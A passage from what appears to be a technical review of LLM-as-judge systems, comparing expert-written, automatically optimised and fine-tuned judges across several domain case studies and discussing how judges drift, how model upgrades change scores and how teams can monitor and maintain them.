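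For essay scoring, the closest comparison of prompting and fine-tuning is the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, but their fine-tuned judge is a different model from the prompted ones, so the test does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Finance seems to lack a comparison that uses the same model and expert labels for both methods, and the legal study below tests only prompts.

### Drug discovery

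*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a judge built for ChatInvent, an AI assistant that helps researchers at AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored 35 answers for completeness, relevance, clear structure and staying within the assistant's scope, which gave 700 labels. Five of the 35 answers were repeats, and the experts gave these the same score as before 82% of the time.

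The experts agreed fairly well on completeness, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, but their kappas on the other three criteria were only 0.12 to 0.27. They read the rubric for scope very differently, with one expert marking 1 answer out of 30 as falling short and another marking 13. The low kappas for relevance and structure partly reflect a lack of bad examples, because no answer got the lowest score from a majority of experts on either criterion.

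Of the four models tested as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the experts' majority vote, differing on 16 of 120 scores, always by one step. Seven of these differences concerned completeness, and the judge was stricter each time. In four of the seven, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column that the instructions called for. In two of those four, an expert had also noticed the missing column but still called the answer complete. The experts considered whether the answer would be useful in practice, while the judge kept to the written requirements.

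A line in the rubric about minor omissions might have fixed this. Granqvist and colleagues instead added labelled examples to the prompt. They drew the examples from 20 of the answers, kept eight in the final prompt and tested it on the other ten answers. Their alignment measure is 1 for identical scores, 0.5 for scores one step apart and 0 for scores two steps apart. Mean alignment rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

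Ten answers with four scores each make 40 scores, so the whole gain amounts to five one-step corrections. If exactly five scores changed, all for the better, and the scores were independent, the McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06. With six scores corrected and one made worse, it would be 0.13. But the scores are not independent, since the four scores for one answer often share a cause, and two or three answers could account for the entire improvement.

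The starting alignment of 0.80 is also puzzling, because 16 one-step differences in 120 scores correspond to an alignment of 0.93. Alignment on the ten test answers would be 0.80 only if all 16 differences fell among them. Otherwise, the two analyses must have scored the judge differently. For example, the second may have used a single run, whereas the first used the majority of three.

After the change, the judge was still too strict on the completeness of five of the 30 answers. It graded 70 new answers and rated only 43% of them complete. If it was also one step too strict on a sixth of these, the experts might have rated nearly 60% complete. The judge's grades still revealed a real fault in ChatInvent, which often ran the right tools but left the location of the results file out of its answer.

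### Records of AI agents at work

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Snowflake, found that GEPA's prompts did better than hand-written ones. (GPA here stands for goal, plan and action.) The judges read records of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. Each judge looked for one kind of failure, such as a poor plan or a badly formed request to a tool. Experts had already marked the errors in these records. For the research agents, the study used 58 records with 289 errors for development and 59 with 281 errors for testing.

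| Share of the experts' errors that the judge found | Generic prompt | With hand-written instructions and examples | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent reasoning (140 errors) | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Poor planning (14 errors) | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |

On planning, the judge found only about three more errors with GEPA's prompt than with the hand-written one, although the gain looks large. On reasoning, it found about seven more. For a coding agent, GEPA had only 15 records for development but raised the share of reasoning errors found from 49.8% with the generic prompt to 83.1%.

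These figures all measure recall, which also rises if a judge simply flags more errors, including false ones. Another LLM decided whether each judge had found an error, and it was stricter than human reviewers. With the same hand-written prompt, the LLM credited the judge of tool use with finding 78.6% of the errors, while human reviewers credited that judge with 96.9%. Some of the difference between prompts could therefore come from how explicitly a judge words its findings. Jia and colleagues also noticed that the judges sometimes flagged real errors that the experts had missed, so the expert labels are incomplete.

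### Translation: expert prompts against GEPA

Smartling, a translation company, compared prompts written by its own experts with prompts produced by GEPA, using a larger set of labels. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) tested how well five models could detect errors in translations from English into six languages and identify each error's type and severity. Professional contract linguists supplied the labels, and in-house staff reviewed them. The test set had 1,250 translations, about 65% of them with errors, and GEPA used roughly 1,900 others to revise and choose prompts.

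The experts wrote one prompt, without examples, for all six languages, while GEPA produced a separate prompt for each language. The table shows F1 scores for judges that did the whole task in one step.

| Model | Detecting errors, expert prompt | Detecting errors, GEPA | Naming the error type, expert prompt | Naming the error type, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
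| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The expert prompts were better at detecting errors with every model, and the difference was statistically significant with three. GEPA's prompts were better at naming the type of error with four models, significantly so with two.

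GEPA's scoring rule may explain part of this pattern. A judge received 1 point for correctly passing a good translation. For correctly flagging a bad one, it received 0.5 points plus up to 0.5 more for identifying the right error type and severity, for a typical total of about 0.75. Flagging therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance of an error is above 1 / 1.75, or 57%. A prompt optimized for this score will miss some errors that a less lenient expert prompt would catch.

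Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues also tested two-step judges, in which GEPA optimised the first step only for correct detection. If the scoring rule were the whole explanation, GEPA's prompts should have detected errors better in this version. They did with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini, but not with the other three models.

None of these judges was good enough to replace a linguist. Their overall quality scores correlated with the linguists' scores at 0.25 at most. If the F1 for detection refers to translations with errors, as is usual, a judge that flagged every translation would score about 0.79, higher than any judge in the table. The study does not report how often two linguists would agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the judges and how much from the labels.

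The experts' prompts need no labels in principle, whereas GEPA used about 1,900. A team could combine the two methods by giving GEPA an expert's prompt as its starting point, but this study did not try that.

### Translation: trained and prompted evaluators on the same annotations

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a shared task in which many teams' evaluation systems score the same translations, and the organisers compare the scores with the same human annotations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 evaluators and 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. For 14 pairs, people marked the errors and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, the score came from a formula based on the number and severity of the errors.

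The organisers measured agreement between the evaluator and the humans at two levels. For whole systems, they checked whether both reached the same conclusion, with similar certainty, about which of two translation systems was better. For each passage, they checked whether both ranked its translations in the same order. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had a professional reference translation.

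| Evaluator | How it works | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, without examples | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted o3, with the reference translation | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted, without examples | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted GPT-4.1 mini | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
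| mr7_2_1 | Gemma 3 27B with a prompt from MIPROv2 | 0.760 | 0.467 |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Smaller model, fine-tuned on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Large prompted models were the best at ranking whole translation systems. On single passages, the fine-tuned evaluators did better than GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 given a simple prompt, and about as well as the more elaborate prompted evaluators. An evaluator can be unreliable on single passages and still rank systems well, because its errors partly cancel out over many passages. A team choosing between two systems could reasonably use a prompted GPT-4.1, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which individual translations need correction.

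The two Gemma evaluators have the most similar base models. The one with the optimised prompt scored higher on whole systems (0.760 to 0.711), while MetricX-25, the fine-tuned one, scored higher on single passages (0.530 to 0.467). The comparison is not controlled, because the prompted model has more than twice as many parameters and MetricX-25 was fine-tuned on WMT scores going back to 2015. No entry used the same Gemma model with an unoptimised prompt, so the effect of the prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, is unknown.

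A team from Nvidia entered both kinds of evaluator and found the same trade-off. Its prompted Qwen evaluator scored higher on systems (0.737 against 0.654), while its fine-tuned evaluator scored higher on passages (0.509 against 0.391). In *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that splitting texts into sentences and using trained evaluators had been more robust across language pairs than LLM-based evaluation on data from the two previous years.

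Most surprisingly, chrF, which only counts character sequences shared with a professional's translation, beat every trained evaluator at both levels, partly because many of the others had no such translation to compare against. The organisers had also chosen harder, longer texts and more varied languages than in earlier years. Trained evaluators may have done worse because these texts differ from their training data, but Lavie and colleagues say that further analysis is needed to explain the result.

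For most language pairs, two people annotated each translation independently. The second set of annotations arrived too late for most of the analysis, so the main figures measure agreement with one person's judgement of each translation. These figures date from 2025, and WMT (2026) has since repeated the evaluation task on a new test set.

### Search relevance: moving a judge to a cheaper model

Dropbox uses a judge to rate how well a document fits a search query in Dash, its tool for searching a company's files and messages. The judge rates documents rather than AI outputs, but Dropbox's method of adapting the prompt applies to both. Human annotators rate the same documents from 1 to 5 and write a short explanation. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, do not describe these annotators as specialists or report how often they agree.

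The original judge ran on OpenAI's o3 with a hand-tuned prompt. That model was too expensive for the number of documents Dropbox wanted to rate, so the team switched to gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, but the old prompt worked less well on it. GEPA then revised the prompt using the size and direction of each error, the annotator's explanation and the judge's reasoning.

The team measured error as the average squared difference from the human ratings, scaled from 0 to 100. GEPA reduced it from 8.83 to 4.86. If 100 means that every document was off by four points, the largest possible gap, the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. The work took one to two days instead of one to two weeks by hand, and the cheaper judge could label 10 to 100 times as many documents for the same money.

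The 45% reduction is for GEPA's prompt relative to one that people had written for a different model. It does not show that GEPA would beat an expert who tuned a prompt for gpt-oss-120b, or that the cheaper judge became as accurate as the o3 judge.

GEPA's early prompts also contained usernames, keywords and whole phrases from the training documents, which helped on those documents but not on others. Some changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. The team added instructions that prohibited both.

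Dropbox then tried Gemma 3 12B, an even smaller model. With the original prompt, 358 of its 856 replies were too badly formatted for the program to read, and each counted as completely wrong. A prompt from MIPROv2 cut the number of unreadable replies to nine, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26.

Nearly all of this improvement may come from formatting. If each unreadable reply counted as an error of 100, these replies contributed about 42 of the original 46.88 points. On that assumption, the average error of the readable replies rose from about 9 to 16, perhaps because the model's replies about the harder documents had previously been unreadable. Dropbox concluded that Gemma was too weak for its most demanding uses. A team that combines formatting and agreement in one score should also report agreement on the readable replies alone.

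For the judge running on o3, which many other systems depended on, the team let the optimiser choose which rules to include in the prompt but not rewrite it. People wrote these one-line rules from their explanations of large errors. One rule was to rate documents more than a year old at least a point lower unless they stay useful over time. This restriction limits how much the prompt can improve, but when a change does harm, the team can see which rule caused it.

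### Law and literature reviews: starting from a detailed prompt

Dropbox and Snowflake both started with prompts that could clearly be improved, because one was written for another model and the other was generic. An optimiser improves a prompt less when an expert has already written detailed instructions for the task.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tested this on decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. Models had to recognise when a sentence supports a particular reading of a statute, and whether it does so by appealing to the wording, the context, the legislature's intention or the statute's purpose. GEPA started from the expert prompts, which explained each criterion with worked examples. One annotator, a doctoral student in law, supplied 1,800 labels for seven yes/no tasks. GEPA used 40% of them, and the rest formed the test set.

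| Model | Mean F1, expert prompts | Mean F1, GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 79.2 |

GEPA gained 0.9 points on average across the four models, but results on single tasks varied much more. For arguments from context, GEPA's prompt raised MiniMax's F1 from 55.6 to 70.8 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 63.5 to 47.9. Each of these tests had only 30 positive cases, and GEPA had chosen its prompt on just 40 cases, so luck may explain much of the variation.

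GEPA's results may also have suffered because it optimised accuracy, while the study reports F1. Three quarters of the correct answers were "no", so a prompt that makes a model answer "no" more often can raise accuracy while lowering F1.

The study had only one annotator, so it cannot show how much lawyers would agree on these labels. They may well disagree, as the legal experts who scored exam answers for *LEXam* did.

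The gain was just as small for literature reviews. In Susnjak (2026), *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, a small Qwen model read titles and abstracts to decide which studies met the criteria for a review of machine learning in software defect prediction. The data were 1,194 labelled records from one published review. GEPA could revise the instructions but not the review's criteria, so the optimiser could not delete a rule the experts needed.

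Mean F1 over five random splits of the records rose from 0.840 to 0.848 with the best of four search budgets. Susnjak compared the budgets on the test records, so this small gain may be slightly too high. Doubling that budget produced a lower F1.

With the smallest budget, the model instead kept more of the relevant studies (93.8%, up from 89.6%) but also let through more irrelevant ones. GEPA's score had encouraged this by penalising a missed study more than an unnecessary one. For a reviewer who reads every selected study in full anyway, the higher recall may matter more than a higher F1.

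## Keeping a judge accurate as its cases change

A judge that does well on its held-out set can still lose agreement with humans later. Kleinkop et al. call this judge drift when the judge stays the same but its cases change. Agreement can also fall because the experts adopt a new policy or someone replaces the judge model.

### Causes of drift and their remedies

Several changes could make the hypothetical judge of dietary advice less accurate. If the service opens to pregnant patients, the dietitians will care about risks that the rubric doesn't cover. If the clinic decides that every answer about supplements must refer the patient to a doctor, many old labels will become wrong. If a stronger model starts writing the answers, its mistakes will probably be rarer and harder to spot. A new version of the judge model may also apply the same rubric differently.

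| What changes | Remedy for a prompted judge | Remedy for a trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| New users or kinds of request | Add the missing rule or examples | Try the same edit, and retrain on new labels if the verdicts do not change |
| New policy | Rewrite the rubric and regrade the affected test cases | Regrade the affected training cases as well, and retrain unless the judge follows the new rubric |
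| Stronger models being judged | Describe the new kinds of mistake, or switch to a stronger judge model | Retrain on answers from the new models |
| New judge model | Retest the prompt and revise it if necessary | Train again, because LoRA matrices and soft prompts fit only one model |

Editing the prompt helps most when an organisation adopts a new policy, because it has already put the rule into words. The edit may work less well on a trained judge, because training may have made the judge insensitive to its prompt, as Huang and colleagues found with early trained judges. Prompt edits help least when the judge cannot recognise a stronger model's mistakes, since telling it to check every step of a calculation does not give it the ability to find the wrong one.

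### Revising a prompt as cases arrive

Kleinkop et al. built PromptOps, a program that monitors a judge and repeatedly revises its prompt. They tested it on streams of 500 chatbot turns from FairBotBench, the set of shopping conversations that Janusko et al. used for soft prompts. The judge scored each turn from 1 to 5, and the program then received the average of three human scores.

The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Five optimisers, used alone or in sequence, revised the judges' prompts: GEPA, SIMBA (which adds rules or examples), a program that rewrites only the rubric, and two programs that only select examples. They revised the prompts after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214, so the judges handled the next 51 turns with prompts based only on cases from before the change.

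The table shows the average error for one type of stream, called Low–First. Each figure is the median of three runs, and the percentages compare the error with that of the unrefined prompt.

| Judge and optimiser | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | After one revision (266–417) | End (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rubric rewriting (medium setting) | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.66 (12% higher) | 0.69 (11% lower) | 0.52 (25% lower) |
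| GPT, GEPA followed by example selection | 0.41 (51% lower) | 0.49 (21% lower) | 0.51 (26% lower) | 0.51 (27% lower) |
| Gemma, rubric rewriting (large setting) | 0.34 (59% lower) | 1.04 (11% higher) | 0.84 (16% lower) | 0.59 (39% lower) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium setting) | 0.35 (59% lower) | 0.58 (31% lower) | 0.52 (46% lower) | 0.47 (51% lower) |

Rubric rewriting gave some of the lowest errors before the shift, but the rewritten rubrics did worse than the original prompt just after it. The GPT judge with the medium setting did much worse still on another type of stream, where its error rose from 0.36 to 1.10 after the shift. After the next revision, its error reached 1.33, about twice the original prompt's error, before falling to 0.44 at the end. On the third type, every refined prompt still did better than the original after the shift.

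The percentages imply that the original prompt's error with the GPT judge on the Low–First streams also fell after the shift, from roughly 0.85 to 0.6. The refined prompts were therefore handling unfamiliar cases and being compared with a more accurate baseline.

The revision after turn 265 may have helped so little because PromptOps chose the new prompt by testing candidates on old cases. By default, it writes candidate prompts from the cases since the last revision and compares them on the batch before those cases. At turn 265, that earlier batch was turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so a prompt that handled the new cases better and the old ones slightly worse would have lost. Only the revision at turn 417 compared prompts on cases from after the shift. Kleinkop et al. also suspect that the prompts had become too specialised in earlier cases, but they did not test the cause. A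 team could reduce this risk by comparing prompts on a mixture of the newest cases and the older kinds it still expects to see.

No optimiser was best for both judges, and a larger search did not always help. In a preliminary test without a shift, SIMBA's medium setting used about 18.7 million tokens with the Gemma judge. Its large setting used 26.3 million but did not lower the error. With three runs per condition, small differences between optimisers could easily be due to chance.

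### When to start a revision

PromptOps can start revisions based on the judge's recent error instead of on a schedule. A revision starts when the average error over the last w labelled turns reaches a threshold, τ. With w = 20 and τ = 0.6, this happens when the last 20 errors add up to at least 12 points. The program then clears the stored errors, so at least w new labels must arrive before the next revision.

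Kleinkop et al. tested this trigger with the GPT judge on the Low–First streams. The table gives the average error over the whole stream.

| Optimiser | Window of 20, τ = 0.4 | Window of 20, τ = 0.6 | Window of 50, τ = 0.4 | Window of 50, τ = 0.6 | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Rubric rewriting | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The smaller window did better in every comparison. The benefit over a schedule is less certain, because Kleinkop et al. report 0.55 elsewhere for what appears to be the same scheduled GEPA runs. If that figure is right, a window of 50 was barely better than a schedule when used with GEPA.

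The best setting may also have worked mainly by revising more often. Even in the judge's best runs, its average error was 0.47, so the error would often have exceeded a threshold of 0.4 as soon as the window was full. This could trigger up to 24 revisions before the end of a stream, compared with six on the schedule. Revising equally often on a fixed schedule would show whether the trigger itself helps.

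A small window detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. If the true average error is 0.5 and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 20 errors will reach 0.6 by chance about 19% of the time. With 50 errors, this falls to about 8%.

The experiment assumed immediate and perfect feedback, with three people's scores available for every turn as soon as the judge had graded it. In practice, labels arrive late, cover few cases and contain mistakes. A team that collects 300 labels a week fills a 20-label window in about half a day, but a team that collects 20 a week needs a week to fill that window and two and a half weeks to fill a 50-label one.

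### How trained judges age

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues studied what happens when a trained judge grades answers from stronger models. They sorted models into an older, weaker group, whose models each solved 17–26% of the olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, whose models each solved 42–50%. Each judging case paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

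They trained three base models on 70,000 examples from either the older or the newer group, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO or both. Below, J is a judge, and its subscript gives the group whose answers it was trained on. The subscript of Acc gives the group whose answers the judge graded.

- Future-proofing = Acc_new(J_old) − Acc_old(J_old)
- Gain from retraining = Acc_new(J_new) − Acc_new(J_old)
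- Backward compatibility = Acc_old(J_new) − Acc_old(J_old)

The largest judge, trained on older answers with SFT and DPO, was right on 71.4% of pairs from older models but only 65.2% of pairs from newer ones. Its future-proofing, the difference between the two, is −6.2 points. A judge trained on newer answers was right on 71.1% of the newer pairs, 5.9 points more than the first judge.

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Gain from retraining | Backward compatibility |
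|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
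| Mistral Small 24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. The untrained base models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse, so a good part of the loss arises because the newer answers come from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining better measures how outdated a judge has become, since it compares two judges on the same cases. That gain was at most 2.0 points with SFT alone and between 4.0 and 7.6 points with the methods that included DPO.

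An outdated judge was still much better than an untrained one. On newer answers, the largest outdated judge scored 65.2%, while its base model scored 38.0%. The retrained judges graded older answers nearly as well as the old judges did, and sometimes better, so a team could usually replace the old judge completely.

The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points there. Both datasets have known correct answers, so the study shows how well judges detect errors. It provides little evidence about how quickly a judge of tone or clarity would lose accuracy.

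New questions could reduce a judge's accuracy more than new models. After the largest judge was trained on newer answers with SFT and DPO, it was right on 81.3% of pairs with fresh answers to its training questions, but only 71.1% of pairs with new questions. With SFT alone, the figures were 50.1% and 47.7%. The stronger methods may have taught the judge the correct answers to particular training questions, which would not help with new ones.

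Singh and colleagues also tested continual training, which updates an existing judge instead of training a new one from the base model. They trained judges already trained with DPO on older answers for one more pass, this time over newer answers. The table shows the judges' accuracy on newer answers to new questions.

| Base model | Outdated judge | After continual training | Newly trained judge |
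|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training adapts a judge to old and new answers in a more balanced way, and that it nearly removes the advantage of training from scratch for two of the models. Their reported accuracies don't support the second claim, because the judges trained from scratch were still about four points ahead. For Ministral and Mistral, the gap between old and new answers narrowed mostly because the judges became worse on the old ones. Continual training took about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for training from scratch, so training for longer might work better.

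The figures for prompts and trained judges are not comparable, because PromptOps changed the mix of scores and measured errors in points on a scale, while the other study changed the models and measured correct choices between pairs. But updating the prompt clearly took far less data. After the shift, PromptOps wrote its first revision from about 100 labelled cases, half of them new. The trained judges learned from 70,000 examples, which was practical only because a program could check the answers. Neither study tested LoRA with a few hundred new labels, which would be the easiest way for a small expert team to update a trained judge.

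### Replacing the judge model

Upgrading a judge model does not necessarily make it a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, testing each upgrade on several datasets. Of the 18 tests, only two showed a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple testing. Both came from upgrading Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion-parameter one, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and brought a smaller gain on a sample from Arena.

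Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined how the scores themselves change. They had old and new versions of three open models grade the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They describe a judge's score as

s = g(w·z + b)

where z holds the judge's assessments of single criteria, w their weights, b its general leniency and g the conversion to a score. Each part that changes calls for a different response.

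| What changes | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, b | All scores move up or down, but the order stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Weights, w | Some outputs change places | Grade the old outputs again with the new judge |
| Conversion, g | Nearly all outputs get the same score | Do not use the new judge with this prompt |

Converting the old scores cannot correct for a change in weights. If the old judge gave two proposals a 4 and the new judge gives them a 3 and a 5, any conversion of the old scores will still give both proposals the same score.

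Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Zhang and Yang describe this mainly as a change in leniency, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, so converting the scores would not preserve every decision. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals, but not clearly so on a broader set. Both new versions were better than their predecessors at distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones.

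Mistral Small 3.2, by contrast, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one, and its lists of defects distinguished good proposals from bad ones, but its final scores no longer did. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same model didn't have this problem when grading code reviews, so a model that tests well in one domain may still fail in another.

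Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on known cases before switching models. The first check is whether the scores bunch together, the second is whether their order changes more than it does between runs of one version, and the third is whether only their overall level has moved. Zhang and Yang set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their results, but the test then gave the expected diagnosis for two more pairs of models.

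### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

When average scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. A vendor can update a hosted model without notice, so the team may not know that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* has the current judge repeatedly regrade the fixed set of human-labelled outputs mentioned earlier, in between live cases. Since those outputs and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels means that the judge has changed.

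Checking this gap too often with an ordinary significance test causes many false alarms. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. One independent test a week at the same level would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

*Who Drifted* treats the evidence as a series of bets, which allows constant checking. The program starts with one imaginary unit of money and, with each regraded output, bets a little that the gap has moved. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40. For one criterion and two directions (more lenient or stricter), an alarm at 40 units therefore limits the total risk of a false alarm to 5%. If the judge has changed and each bet multiplies the money by 1.05 on average, the alarm comes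 after about 76 regraded outputs.

In the experiments, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When a stricter judge prompt made the product appear worse, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and in all 240 runs on summaries. The team has to regrade the fixed outputs often enough that the alarm about the judge comes before, or soon after, the alarm about the product.

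Only fresh human labels reveal that users are asking new questions or that the experts have changed their policy, because neither change affects the old outputs or stored labels in a fixed set.

### A maintenance routine

Netflix collected such labels every week while it tested its explanations of why a viewer might like a title. The team drew about 300 explanations each time and had at least three people label each one. Each sample had the same proportions of explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected. It gave extra weight to new titles, where problems were most likely. Kong and colleagues describe the routine in detail, and the company's October post gives the same outline, according to FORSMILE.

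Including rejected explanations matters because a sample of only published ones would never show that the judge had become too strict. The fixed mix makes results comparable from week to week, but agreement on this sample does not estimate agreement across all explanations.

The alarm level depends on the human raters. Netflix compares the judge and each rater with the majority label and requires

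judge's result ≥ average of the raters − 2 × standard deviation of the raters

It applies this rule to the share of bad explanations caught, the share of good ones passed, and agreement on the reasons for failure. If three raters catch 90%, 84% and 78% of the bad explanations, their average is 84% and their standard deviation is 6 points, so the judge must catch at least 72%.

Harder samples widen this margin only when they make the raters' results more unequal, because that is what the standard deviation measures. Kong and colleagues argue that the margin widens automatically because people disagree more, but raters can disagree and still get equal results. If all three catch 84% but miss different cases, the standard deviation is zero and the judge must also reach 84%. The raters also help to decide the majority label, which raises their results relative to the judge's.

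A weekly sample of 300 explanations leaves considerable uncertainty. If 60 of them are bad, a catch rate of 84% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the judge narrowly misses a threshold one week, the team could label more cases before changing the rubric.

When an alarm goes off, the team should investigate the labels as well as the judge. At Meta, Luo and Gao have a person and the judge grade each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a more reliable reviewer sees both verdicts and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. This saves expert time, but it cannot catch mistakes that the person and the judge both make, and the judge's reasoning may sway the reviewer. Having experts grade a smaller sample without seeing any verdicts would check for both problems.

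Before putting a new version of the judge into use, the team should run it on recent cases and on a fixed regression set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly. MagicSchool keeps two fixed sets. One contains the severe failures described earlier, and the other is a benchmark that Rohlfs and colleagues use to measure how often a judge raises a flag. The final versions of their 21 judges flagged a median of 0.04% of the benchmark's cases. A sudden rise in that rate would point to false alarms, while a missed severe failure would show that the judge had become too lenient. When the policy changes, the team has to regrade its fixed sets, or it will keep testing judges against the old standard.

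At Netflix, an alarm starts a new round of rubric revision, using a pool of cases that includes the recent labels. The new rubric then needs human approval. The judge never fell below the alarm level during the five-week test, so this automatic response is still untested in live use. The weekly reviews still found weak explanations, such as comparisons of two stand-up specials that had the same catalogue labels but came from very different cultural settings.

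To roll back a judge, a team needs the old rubric, the examples, the output format, the program that extracts the score, and the exact model version or trained weights. If a vendor has withdrawn the old model, restoring the prompt will not restore the old verdicts, so a team that depends on comparable scores over several years may prefer an open model whose weights it can store. When a team changes models, it can grade a few hundred stored outputs with both versions to see how much of any jump in the scores comes from the judge.
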